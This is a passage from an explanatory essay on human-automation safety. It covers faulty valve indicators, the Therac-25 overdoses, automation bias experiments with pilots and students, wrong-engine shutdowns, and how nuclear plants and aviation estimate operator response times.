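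Both analysts worked for Boeing. One trained pilots to use the 777's checklist and the other was an expert in its design, and Boorman acknowledges that they "were not unbiased". No experiment has verified their probabilities, and some of the accident records were incomplete. The search also missed some accidents, so the true totals could be higher. But the formula counts accidents prevented without subtracting any that the new checklist might cause, for instance if crews looked less carefully at their switches because the software was checking them.

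The study therefore gives a reasonable argument that sensing and alerts are worth having, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

### When the indicator is wrong

The President's Commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident found that the plant had installed the relief-valve light after the same valve stuck open a year before the accident. The light showed only the command sent to the valve, so it could not reveal that the valve had stuck open again. The commission concluded that the light contributed to the confusion during the accident.

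Even a sensor on the valve itself can mislead, as operators at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama found on 23 October 2010. They had shut down Unit 1 for refuelling and were starting one of two cooling loops that remove the reactor's leftover heat. The control room lights showed that a large valve in the loop was open and the pump was running, but the instruments showed no flow. The operators stopped the pump after 110 seconds and had the other loop in service 16 minutes after the first attempt.

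TVA, the utility that runs the plant, explains in *Licensee Event Report 50-259/2010-003, Revision 2* (2012) that the valve's disc, the part that blocks the water, had come off the stem that moves it and was wedged shut. The lights showed the valve as open because its motor was in the open position, but the disc was still blocking the water. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Broken Valve in Emergency System at LaSalle Nuclear Plant* describes a similar failure at a plant in Illinois, where the motor could turn the stem in the opening direction without moving the disc.

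TVA traced the Browns Ferry failure to undersized threads on a part from 1968 or 1969. The disc had separated from the stem before November 2008, but the loop still worked in March 2009. So the lights may have shown an open valve while the path was blocked for up to 19 months after that.

Nobody noticed because the valve normally stands open while the loop waits for use, and with no pump running there is no flow to check. Checking the effect has a serious weakness here, because standby equipment may show no effect until someone needs it. Regular tests can reveal such faults, but TVA had left this valve out of a testing programme in 2004 after wrongly classifying it as "passive".

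In some of the fires the plant had to plan for, operators would have depended on this loop, and the blocked valve would have left them without cooling flow until they found an alternative. The regulator issued a red finding, which TVA appealed, according to the NRC's *Browns Ferry Red Finding and Notice of Violation* (2011). It was the first red finding since 2003, and an NRC official interviewed for ENR's *NRC will rule by month's end on TVA nuclear plant's safety status* said it was just short of an order to shut the plant down.

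According to Nuclear Engineering International, the US engineering code now requires someone to go and observe valves that have remote indicators at least once every two years, and the NRC wants plants to supplement the lights with flow meters or other instruments. Scarbrough (2021) reports in *NRC Public Meeting on June 14, 2021* that the body that writes the code has since offered a way to extend the two-year interval for valves whose stem and disc are not prone to separate. This extension seems sensible, provided plants classify their valves correctly.

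Valves still fail in this way. TVA's *Final Evaluation of 10 CFR 21 Notification* (2026) describes a steam valve at Browns Ferry's Unit 3 that could not open or close as required because its stem had broken. The break was found during troubleshooting in March 2024, when the stem turned too far.

### When the operator cannot tell what the machine has registered

Operators also need to know whether the machine has registered their commands. Operators of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, could not tell. The machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government records.

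The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, was entering a prescription for electrons and typed "x" for X-ray by mistake. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e", and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen displayed "verified" and "beam ready", so she turned on the beam.

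The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which meant that the dose had been either too high or too low, but the hospital's manuals did not explain this message. The dose display showed 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested, which suggested that the dose was too low. The machine often paused for minor reasons, so she pressed the key to continue, and the same thing happened again.

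The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He had been prescribed 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Simulations later suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, and he died five months after the accident.

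The cause was the speed of the correction. After the operator finished entering data, one part of the software read the treatment mode and then took about 8 seconds to set up the magnets that steer the beam. If she changed the mode during that time, this part did not detect the change, but another part did and moved the machine's turntable to match the new mode. The turntable was then set for electrons while other settings were still for X-rays. As far as Leveson and Turner could determine, the software did not check for such a mismatch.

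An experienced operator was more likely to trigger the fault because she could make the correction faster. Three weeks later, the same operator corrected the same typing mistake for another patient, who died within a month. She remembered exactly what she had done, so the hospital's physicist was able to reproduce the malfunction once he had practised typing fast enough. The manufacturer's engineer could not reproduce it until the physicist told him to type quickly.

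The dose display should have shown the effect of the treatment, but it showed an underdose during a massive overdose, probably because the radiation had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. The patient was a better source of information, but the operator had no working connection to him. An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same software error but injured no one, because separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, and the error only blew fuses and tripped breakers.

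Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, use the case to define what an operator can know. By their definition, the operator knows a fact at some moment only if it is true in every possible situation that would give her the same information at that moment. They compare two possible histories in which she makes the same correction and sees the same screens, but the machine processes the correction, and so becomes ready, in only one. She therefore cannot know that the machine is ready, whatever the screens display.

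Moses and Shamo also give two tests for a satisfactory design. The operator's conclusions from the display and her training must be true, and she must always be able to recognize a dangerous state. The Therac-25 fails both. They prove that no amount of training could have solved this, since no rule for reading the screen can distinguish two situations in which the screen is the same. Their solution is to change the design so that the display shows when the machine has processed the new values.

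If an astronaut moves a switch at the software's request and the software doesn't detect the change, each may wait for the other to act. A message such as "switch registered, waiting for the valve" would tell the astronaut which of them must act next.

### How sure can the software be?

By Moses and Shamo's definition, software knows that a valve is closed only if the valve is closed in every possible situation that gives the same reading. Software can hardly ever know this, because a talkback can show "closed" when the valve is open. The software can still work out how likely each situation is.

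The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an operator has moved a switch to close a valve, and valves of this type close 98 percent of the time. If the valve has closed, the talkback reads "closed" 99 percent of the time. If the valve is still open, the talkback wrongly reads "closed" 10 percent of the time.

The talkback reads "closed". This could happen in two ways:

- The valve is open and the talkback is wrong: 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0020.
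- The valve is closed and the talkback is right: 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702.

The chance that the valve is still open is the first number divided by the sum of both, 0.0020 / 0.9722, or about 0.2 percent.

Now suppose the pressure keeps falling. The probability of this is 0.95 if the valve is open but only 0.05 if it is closed, since the leak would then have to be somewhere the valve does not isolate. Multiplying each of the earlier numbers by the matching probability gives 0.0019 for an open valve and 0.0485 for a closed one. The chance that the valve is open is now 0.0019 / 0.0504, or about 3.8 percent.

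The falling pressure makes an open valve about 18 times as likely as before, but the valve is still probably closed. The software should mainly look for a leak elsewhere. It could also ask the operator to check the valve, which takes little effort and would show whether it is open.

The result depends heavily on what the indicator measures. Suppose the plant has a light like the one at Three Mile Island, which shows only the command. It reads "closed" with a probability of 0.99 whether or not the valve has moved, so the reading carries no information about the valve:

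| Evidence so far | Chance the valve is open, with a talkback | Chance the valve is open, with a command light |
|---|---|---|
| The operator has moved the switch | 2% | 2% |
| The indicator reads "closed" | 0.2% | 2% |
| The pressure keeps falling | 3.8% | 28% |

With the command light, an open valve is a serious possibility that the software should check at once. The chance that the valve is open also depends on how reliably it closes. If this valve had a history of jamming and closed only 80 percent of the time, that chance would be 32 percent even with the talkback.

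The calculation also assumes that the talkback and the pressure reading do not go wrong for the same reason. This is fairly safe for two separate instruments, but not for two readings of the same one. If the software read the talkback again and counted it as new evidence, the chance of an open valve would appear to drop from 0.2 percent to 0.02 percent. But a talkback with a broken circuit will probably give the same wrong reading every time, so the second reading adds very little. The shuttle program's 10-second wait helped with readings that had not settled yet, but waiting cannot correct a stuck talkback.

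### Testing a diagnosis by repairing the fault

A repair can test the diagnosis. If the valve is closed and the pressure still falls, the software's diagnosis may be wrong or incomplete.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with A-Prolog*, Balduccini and Gelfond turn this idea into an algorithm. Their example is a circuit in which closing a switch activates a relay, the relay closes a second switch, and a bulb lights up. The program closes the first switch, but the bulb stays dark. Either the bulb has failed by itself, or a power surge has damaged both the relay and the bulb.

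The program then works as follows:

1. It picks an explanation that fits everything observed so far, for instance that only the bulb has failed.
2. It tests the parts that this explanation blames. If a part turns out to be sound, the program records the result and looks for another explanation.
3. If the parts are faulty, it has them repaired and checks whether the bulb lights up.
4. If the bulb is still dark, it adds this observation to its records and starts again.

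In the example, the test in step 2 correctly identifies the bulb as faulty, but the new bulb stays dark too. Bulb failure alone cannot explain this, so the program concludes that there was a surge and has the relay repaired as well. Only the result of replacing the bulb shows that something else is also broken.

Balduccini and Gelfond's method depends on the strong assumptions that observations are correct, repairs always work and nothing else breaks in the meantime. It also leaves out intermittent faults, which may disappear after an unrelated repair.

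Assuming that a repair worked is particularly risky when a person does it. Suppose the software asks an operator to replace a bulb, and the operator replaces the wrong one and reports that the job is done. The original bulb stays dark, and the software wrongly diagnoses a faulty relay. A dark bulb after the repair is evidence against the diagnosis of a faulty bulb only if there is good evidence that the repair took place. Software should therefore confirm the action as well as the effect, even though the effect is what matters in the end.

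People also have to accept what the test shows. After a Therac-25 overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, blamed a faulty microswitch. In September it modified the machines and told users that its analysis showed the modified machines were at least 100,000 times safer. In December, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns after treatment on one of them.

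This should have cast doubt on the diagnosis, or at least on the claim that the machine was now safe. Instead, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused the burns, and the hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed it was an overdose because of the new safety devices. They considered the patient's heating pad, but an X-ray showed that its wires did not match the burns, and they eventually recorded the cause as unknown. They examined the patient again only after the machine overdosed a second patient there, in January 1987, and found that the first had been in constant pain from a radiation injury.

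## Do operators check what the software asks of them?

The hospital staff in Yakima saw a patient's striped burns but gave more weight to the machine's new safety devices. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, without checking other evidence. When software asks people to act, the operator may be the last person who could notice that a request is wrong.

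*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five experiments, distinguishes two errors. People make a commission error when they follow an automated instruction without verifying it, or despite evidence against it. For example, the software asks the operator to close the wrong valve, and the operator closes it. People make an omission error when they fail to respond to a problem because the aid did not detect it. For example, a gauge shows the pressure falling, but the software makes no request and the operator does nothing.

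### When the aid is silent or wrong

In Skitka's first experiment, 80 students flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, they had 10 seconds to press the matching button. Half the students also had an aid that announced such events and told them what to do.

Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have caught all 12 errors by glancing at them. The table shows the average number of correct responses.

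| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 is calculated from the totals and isn't impressive, because students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it did not report, compared with 3 percent for students without it. They also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, and only one student followed none of the six.

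Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, because it was usually right. It raised their success rate by about 13 percentage points on the events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 points on the others. At those rates, the aid would not be worth using if it failed on more than about one event in five. This estimate assumes that people wouldn't check more often as the aid got worse, which is doubtful. It also treats all errors as equal, but closing the wrong valve during a leak could do more harm than many correct responses could make up for.

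The students thought the aid was fallible. On average, they guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more of its wrong instructions.

Airline pilots also follow false messages. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alert display falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could show a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although they said on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

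Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions after simulated flights were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An operator who sincerely reports having checked the instruments may therefore be wrong.

### The NASA checklist experiment

A checklist can affect how carefully pilots look at the aircraft even when its instructions are correct. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Segal (1994), in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, describes the experiment in detail and reuses its video recordings.

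Twenty-four pilots from one US airline formed twelve two-person crews, and four crews used each checklist:

- The paper version was a card for normal procedures and a booklet for problems.
- With the manual-sensed version, a pilot touched each item on a screen to acknowledge it. The system then checked the item, and either moved on or turned the line amber if the item was incomplete.
- The automatic-sensed version scanned all the items as soon as the crew opened the checklist and turned the completed ones green. The crew dealt only with the rest. It could sense about 70 percent of the items.

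After a day of training, each crew flew a series of short trips in California. On the last one, a bird strike damaged both engines soon after takeoff. A fire warning flashed for nine seconds, with no other sign of fire. The right engine was in much worse condition than the left, with very little thrust and very low readings. The crew had to decide whether to shut down an engine and, if so, which one.

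Mosier, Palmer and Degani analysed these decisions in *Electronic Checklists* (1992). Segal reports that one of the four crews with paper checklists shut down the left engine, which was the wrong one, as did five of the eight crews with electronic checklists. The crews that kept both engines running discussed more information about the aircraft's state. Mosier and colleagues concluded that a checklist can discourage crews from gathering information if it leads them to rely on its display of the aircraft's state instead of on the aircraft's own instruments.

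These groups are very small. Suppose that six of the twelve crews were going to shut down an engine whichever checklist they had. Random assignment would then have put at most one of those six in the paper group about 27 percent of the time. Segal notes that Mosier did no rigorous statistical analysis.

The count of six crews may also include some that shut down the right engine, because Segal writes in another passage that Mosier counted any engine shutdown as wrong. Aviation Today reports shutdowns by 25 percent of crews with paper checklists and 75 percent of those with "auto-sensing equipment". If these figures come from this experiment, they represent only one crew and three crews.

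An experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit gave the best ratings to crews using the automatic checklist, scoring them 4.3 out of 5 for communication and decision-making, compared with 3.8 and 3.9 for the other groups. Two other experts' ratings showed no systematic difference. The experiment gives a reason to worry about sensed items but cannot show that they made crews more likely to choose the wrong engine.

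### Wrong-engine shutdowns in real accidents

In January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737 flying from London to Belfast crashed near Kegworth, killing 47 passengers. One of its engines had malfunctioned, and the crew had shut down the other. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch confirmed the mistake in a bulletin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine in British Crash, Probers Find*. The bulletin appeared to discount faulty instruments or wiring as the cause but did not explain the pilot's action.

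Human Factors 101's *Kegworth* reports that the crew believed they had shut down the faulty engine but soon realized their mistake. The aircraft lost all power and came down on a motorway.

A sensor on the engine control could not have caught this error. The crew moved a control and its engine stopped, so a check of either the action or its immediate effect would have passed. To catch the error, the software would have had to compare the engine that stopped with the engine that was failing.

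The crash of a Jeju Air jet at Muan, South Korea, on 29 December 2024 may be another case, and it closely resembles the NASA scenario. Birds had damaged both engines. The Korean journalist 권 (2026), in *“무안공항 참사, 조종사 ‘큰 실수’ 있었다” NYT 주장…논란 예상*, reports on a New York Times analysis. The flight recorders showed that someone had cut off the left engine's fuel and pulled its fire switch. The aircraft lost all electrical power just after the pilots pulled that switch. Video from the ground showed the right engine in worse trouble. The newspaper concluded that the pilots may have reacted too quickly and shut down the wrong engine.

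South Korean investigators had given the victims' families a similar account in July 2025. The families objected that it shifted blame to the pilots and played down the government's responsibility for a concrete mound that held landing equipment. The New York Times also treated the mound as a decisive factor, so even if the pilots chose the wrong engine, that was only part of the cause.

### Looking at the evidence without using it

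An obvious remedy is to show operators the readings behind a diagnosis so they can check it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested how well people use such readings. They trained 56 engineering students to deal with faults, such as leaking or blocked valves, in a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When an alarm sounded, the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair.

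One group of 14 students worked without help, and each of the other three groups had a different aid. The first gave a diagnosis. The second added a list of actions for the student to carry out. The third asked for the student's consent and then carried out the actions itself. Manzey and colleagues warned the students that the aids could be wrong and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

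The aids worked well at first. Students who had one chose the correct repair almost every time, compared with about 91 percent of the time for the group without help. After 18 correct diagnoses, each aid gave a wrong one:

| Group | Students who got this fault wrong |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and a list of actions | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and actions, carried out with consent | 5 of 14 |

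The differences between the three aids are small enough to be due to chance. The experiment found no evidence that operators catch more wrong diagnoses when they have to carry out the steps themselves, though with only 14 students in each group, it could have missed a moderate difference.

Eleven of the eighteen students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to detect the error. These eleven had spent less time on each reading than the students who caught it. Manzey and colleagues compare this to "looking-but-not-seeing". A software record showing only that an operator opened the right screen is therefore weak evidence that the operator checked anything.

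### Does a second person help?

Aviation has long used a second person as a check. The Flight Safety Foundation noted in 1995 that some airlines require both pilots to confirm each checklist item. For an engine shutdown, one pilot puts a hand on the control and names it, then pulls it only after the other pilot has visually checked that it is the right one.

Skitka's second experiment tested whether two people make fewer errors than one. It used the same simulated flights as the first, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" flew and pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" also watched for events and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

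On average, the pilots missed 1.85 of the six silent events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The pairs did no better than the students who worked alone. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same conclusion in their published account.

This result is surprising if we think of a second person as an independent check. One person misses about 31 percent of the silent events. If two people's misses were independent, both would miss only about 10 percent, and an experiment of this size should have detected such a large improvement. One possible explanation is social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort when they share a task. Another is that both people relied on the same aid, so they missed the same events when it gave no alert.

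The experiment's results may not hold for real crews, because the participants were students and the co-pilots were busy with arithmetic. A related NASA study with pilots found that two-person crews also made these errors, but it did not test pilots working alone for comparison.

What the second person checks also matters. In the engine procedure, the second pilot checks that the first pilot's hand is on the control for the engine they have agreed to shut down. This should catch a hand on the wrong control, but not a wrong diagnosis. If both pilots have mistakenly agreed that the left engine is faulty, the second pilot will confirm that the hand is on the left engine's control. To catch the mistake, the second pilot would have to read the engine instruments separately, preferably before hearing what the first pilot thinks.

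Confirmation also takes attention away from other tasks. Segal quotes a pilot's report to NASA's confidential safety database about an engine shutdown in which the first officer checked the captain's hand position for each item. While the first officer was doing this, the aircraft flew past its destination, and the crew landed at the wrong airport.

### Errors that people make without an aid

The case against automated aids looks weaker given how people perform from memory. In *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, Au asked 16 Boeing 737 pilots to talk through five emergencies in front of a poster of the flight deck. Each emergency had steps that pilots are supposed to know by heart. Au told the pilots that the study was about the aircraft's alerting system so that they wouldn't prepare. One pilot guessed the real purpose, so Au analysed the results of the other 15.

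The pilots made 23 errors in choosing a checklist, and Au thought most of these happened because they fixated on one prominent cue. In a scenario with a surging engine, only two of the 15 pilots reached the right checklist, and one of them did so only after Au had used the word "surging". When both engines failed, pilots added steps of their own. Some were willing to let the engines overheat during a restart, which could have permanently damaged engines that had only temporarily lost power.

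Au also describes an earlier study of emergency descents. Crews who worked from memory sometimes forgot to extend the speedbrake, so they took longer to reach a safe altitude than crews who stopped to read the checklist.

Au's study had no group with an automated aid, so it cannot show how many of these errors such an aid would have prevented. Real pilots would also have had a colleague and actual instruments. But the errors were common even without the stress of an emergency, and a sensible comparison has to count them.

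Operators can also realize they have the wrong procedure by reading it. Four of Au's pilots chose the low oil pressure checklist when an engine would not start properly on the ground. Two of them realized their mistake because the steps, such as preparing to land on one engine, made no sense for an aircraft that had not taken off. Software that shows one request at a time would take away this chance to catch the mistake, so it seems better to let operators see upcoming steps.

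### Experts and AI advice

The students in Skitka's and Manzey's experiments had little to lose by making a mistake. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some reason to expect professionals to do better. It found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their work, while many of the others tested online workers who had no stake in the outcome. The evidence was much weaker in the studies that found bias in experts doing realistic tasks.

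That is encouraging, but the pilots who shut down engines because of a false message were also experts doing a realistic task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

Researchers are now testing how people in other professions respond to deliberately wrong AI advice. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), clinicians made decisions about twelve medical emergencies with a simulated AI system that was right 75 percent of the time. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public classified aircraft as friendly or enemy. They answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. This design can separate people whom the advice misled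 from those who would have been wrong anyway. A similar test with pilots or control-room operators would be valuable, since the evidence about them still comes largely from older simulators and simpler aids.

### Getting operators to check

Telling people to check does little to reduce errors. In Skitka's second experiment, students told that they *must* verify the aid's instructions did not make significantly fewer errors than students told that they *could*. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference either.

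Teaching students about the two errors and how people come to make them did help. These students still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, more than two in five, compared with 3.84 for students who had learned only that they could verify instructions.

Operators may learn better from experiencing failures. Manzey and colleagues report from earlier experiments that people checked an aid less thoroughly if it had never failed during their training. Their second experiment found that a failure affected people's behaviour more strongly than a run of correct advice. Simulator training for software that makes requests should therefore include some wrong requests, as well as faults that trigger no request.

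A sense of responsibility may also lead operators to check more, but it is hard to impose. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make pilots feel accountable for their performance, and the attempt had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people anyway.

The wording of the advice can also matter. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on ice forming on an aircraft. One aid showed pilots where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Correct advice from either aid improved the pilots' decisions and wrong advice harmed them, but the harm was greater with the aid that recommended an action. A request always recommends an action, so it carries this risk.

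Software could reduce the risk by asking a question before it makes the request. Before asking a pilot to shut down the left engine, for example, it could ask which engine shows less thrust, without saying which answer it expects. The pilot would have to read the instruments to answer, and a reply of "right" would reveal the conflict while both engines were still running. None of these experiments tested such a question. Answering it would take time and attention, so it makes most sense for actions that are dangerous or hard to undo.

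This kind of question cannot prevent omission errors, because it appears only after the software detects a fault. Skitka's training did not reduce these errors either. Operators could instead read the important gauges at fixed intervals, even when there is no alarm.

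## How fast do operators respond, and how much time do they need?

Every check an operator makes before acting takes time, and some faults leave very little of it. The time available runs from the first sign of a fault until it is too late to prevent the harm. The time required is how long people need to notice the fault, diagnose it, decide and act, plus the time the action needs to take effect. The margin is the difference between them:

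margin = time available − time required

If the margin is negative, the harm comes first, however good the request was.

### Where the time goes

Suppose a tank is leaking and will be empty in 12 minutes. An operator has to go to another room and close a valve by hand. The times in this example are invented.

| Part of the response | Time | What could make it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm | 30 s | The operator is away from the panel |
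| Diagnosing the leak | 2 min | The instruments disagree |
| Deciding to close the valve | 30 s | A supervisor has to agree |
| Reaching the valve | 4 min | A locked door, smoke, protective clothing |
| Closing it | 1 min | A stiff handwheel |
| Waiting for the leak to stop | 30 s | Liquid remains in the pipe beyond the valve |
| Total | 8 min 30 s | |

The margin is 3 minutes 30 seconds. Software that diagnosed the leak in a few seconds could add about two minutes to it, but the operator would still have to walk to the valve.

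The available time runs from the first sign of the fault, which may come well before the request. If the software spends 3 minutes on tests before requesting action, the operator has 9 minutes left, but a timer that starts with the request would leave out those 3 minutes.

Engineers also have to avoid counting the wait for the effect twice. Those who set the deadline at the last moment when closing the valve would still help have already allowed for that 30-second wait, so they should leave the last row out of the total.

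### How nuclear plants show that an action fits

After a fire, some nuclear plants rely on operators to work valves and switches outside the control room. The goal is hot shutdown, a stable condition in which the chain reaction has stopped but the reactor is still hot. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, October 2007) gives NRC staff criteria for judging whether a plant can depend on these actions.

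The guide distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action that a crew completes in time once in three attempts is feasible, but it is reliable only if different crews can repeat it with a high success rate as conditions vary.

A plant's analysis has four parts:

1. Estimate the time available, allowing for how fast the fire might spread and how late the detectors might react.
2. Estimate the time to diagnose the problem and carry out the action, and support the estimate with a timed demonstration.
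3. Compare the two. If the action fits, it is feasible.
4. Allow for anything that could make a real response slower than the demonstration. If the action still fits, it can count as reliable.

The fourth part matters because a demonstration leaves out much of what makes a fire difficult, such as smoke, water on the floor and a crowd of firefighters in the corridor. Operators may have to pretend to turn a valve because the reactor is running. They may also start from a convenient place, while in a real fire the person needed could be on the far side of the plant.

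In 2004, as part of work on a new rule, the NRC asked a panel of experts how much extra time is enough. Their answers suggested a factor of 2, so an action demonstrated in 10 minutes would need 20 minutes available. The NRC later dropped the rule but kept the exercise as an appendix, which states that plants do not always have to show a factor of 2. Under a factor of 2, the valve action in the example would need 17 minutes and has only 12, so it would fail despite its positive margin.

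When a demonstration takes too long, a plant can store the tools next to the valve, divide the work among more people or find a different route. If none of this helps, it can protect the equipment by other means, such as fire barriers. It can also recalculate the time available using less pessimistic assumptions. This is legitimate if the first calculation was a deliberate worst case, but it deserves suspicion because it increases the time margin without shortening the response.

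Crews have to repeat the demonstration periodically if the action is complex, for instance if several people must do things in a fixed order, but ordinary training is enough for simple actions. One plant's evaluation under these criteria, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, is 98 pages long and includes photographs of the equipment operators would handle, sketches of the fire areas and an estimate of how quickly the smoke detectors respond.

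A separate standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, covers the accidents that a plant's design has to withstand. Its 1984 edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*, set time tests for deciding whether an operator could perform a safety action or whether the plant had to automate it. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec's summary of a later edition, the intervals were the minimum time a design had to provide before its safety analysis could count on an operator. Operators were expected to act faster than this, so the intervals did not predict their response times.

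The American Nuclear Society published the current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*, in 2019 and reaffirmed it in October 2024. It gives methods for identifying actions with a time limit, calculating and validating the times, and tracking them afterwards. The times need tracking because one that was correct when the plant opened can become wrong after someone moves a ladder or adds a locked door. The NRC also reviews plant modifications that affect the timing of people's tasks and could matter for safety, such as replacing an automatic action with a manual one.

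Engineers also use a much simpler rule of thumb, that a design should not depend on any operator action in the first 30 minutes after an accident begins. It is easy to apply because it requires no measurements. But an operator needs far less than 30 minutes to press a button on the panel, and could need more for a job that involves finding tools, putting on breathing apparatus and crossing the plant.

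### Measured response times

Pilots' response times to urgent alerts are among the better measured. In simulator studies from the early 1980s, Boucek and colleagues timed pilots' responses to alerts that required immediate action. The pilots, who were sitting within reach of the controls, took 2 to 3 seconds to detect the message, 5 to 6 seconds to decide what to do and 1 to 2 seconds to begin doing it. The researchers concluded that designers should allow 8 to 11 seconds in total, more than half of it for deciding.

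Pilots can be faster when the message leaves little to decide. In early simulator tests of the airliner collision-avoidance system, Chappell and colleagues (1989) found that pilots moved the controls between 1 and 7 seconds after an instruction to climb or descend. In tests of a later version, a warning about the other aircraft came 40 seconds before the instruction, and pilots typically responded in less than 2 seconds. They also received several instructions during the simulation, so practice may partly explain the faster responses. When the system reversed an instruction, for example from "descend" to "climb", pilots took longer than usual to respond.

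The standard deviation in the later tests was 1.4 seconds, which is large when a typical response took under 2 seconds. Response times can't be negative, so a spread this wide suggests that most responses were quick and a few were much slower.

Responses are slower still when people do not understand what the machine is doing. Dehais and colleagues (2015) told pilots in a simulator to speed up and descend. The automation then levelled the aircraft off to stop it from going too fast. Only 7 of the 16 pilots worked out what was happening and reduced their speed, taking 18 seconds on average. When the display showed the conflict, all the pilots responded correctly and faster.

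The 18-second average leaves out the nine pilots, more than half the total, who never gave the right response and so would have missed any time limit. A designer who saw only the average might set a 30-second limit and wrongly expect nearly everyone to meet it.

Investigators have allowed much more time for a complicated emergency than for a single alert. After an Airbus ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, US investigators ran simulations to test whether it could have reached an airport. They allowed the crew 35 seconds to recognize the bird strike, see how much thrust they had lost and decide where to go. They chose that figure by judgement and cited no measurements to support it.

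### Why an average is not enough

Response times often have a shape like the one in the collision-avoidance tests, with many quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. A common way to describe this is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows the familiar bell curve. It has two parameters. The median *m* is the time that half of all responses beat, and the log standard deviation *σ* describes the spread. The chance that a response takes longer than a limit *L* is

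P(*T* > *L*) = 1 − Φ(ln(*L*/*m*) / *σ*),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

As an invented example, suppose operators have a median response time of 60 seconds and *σ* is 0.6, so about two thirds of responses take between 33 and 109 seconds. With a limit of 120 seconds, ln(120/60) / 0.6 is 1.16, so about 12 percent of responses are too late. The mean is 72 seconds, and a designer who looked only at the mean would think 120 seconds left plenty of room.

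The table shows how much the spread matters. The median is 60 seconds in every column.

| Limit | Late if *σ* = 0.3 | Late if *σ* = 0.6 | Late if *σ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 120 s | 1% | 12% | 22% |
| 180 s | 0.01% | 3% | 11% |
| 240 s | Less than 0.001% | 1% | 6% |

If the time limit is twice the median response time, 99 percent of responses meet it when response times vary little, but only 78 percent do when they vary widely. Judging whether a factor of 2 is safe therefore requires measuring that variation.

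The result also depends on which crew's time the designer doubles. In the middle column, about one crew in six would respond in 33 seconds or less. If the only demonstration took 33 seconds, doubling it would give a limit of 66 seconds, and about 44 percent of responses would take longer. The NRC accepts that only one crew may demonstrate an action in a given training cycle, and expects the extra time to cover the differences between crews. It is more likely to do so if the demonstrating crew responds at a typical speed.

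Some operators may never respond, as in the experiment by Dehais and colleagues. If 5 percent of operators miss the request, the share of failures at 180 seconds rises from 3 to 8 percent, and no time limit, however long, can bring it below 5 percent. The time available can vary too. If its median is 120 seconds and its log standard deviation is 0.4, the chance that the operator is too late rises from 12 to 17 percent. This assumes that the response time and the time available are independent, which is optimistic, because a fire that spreads quickly leaves less time and may also slow the operator by filling the route to the valve with smoke.

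The lognormal curve is an assumption. Measurements from a few dozen people can give a fair estimate of the median response time but little information about the slowest 1 percent, whom a safety limit has to allow for.

### When people know that a fault is coming

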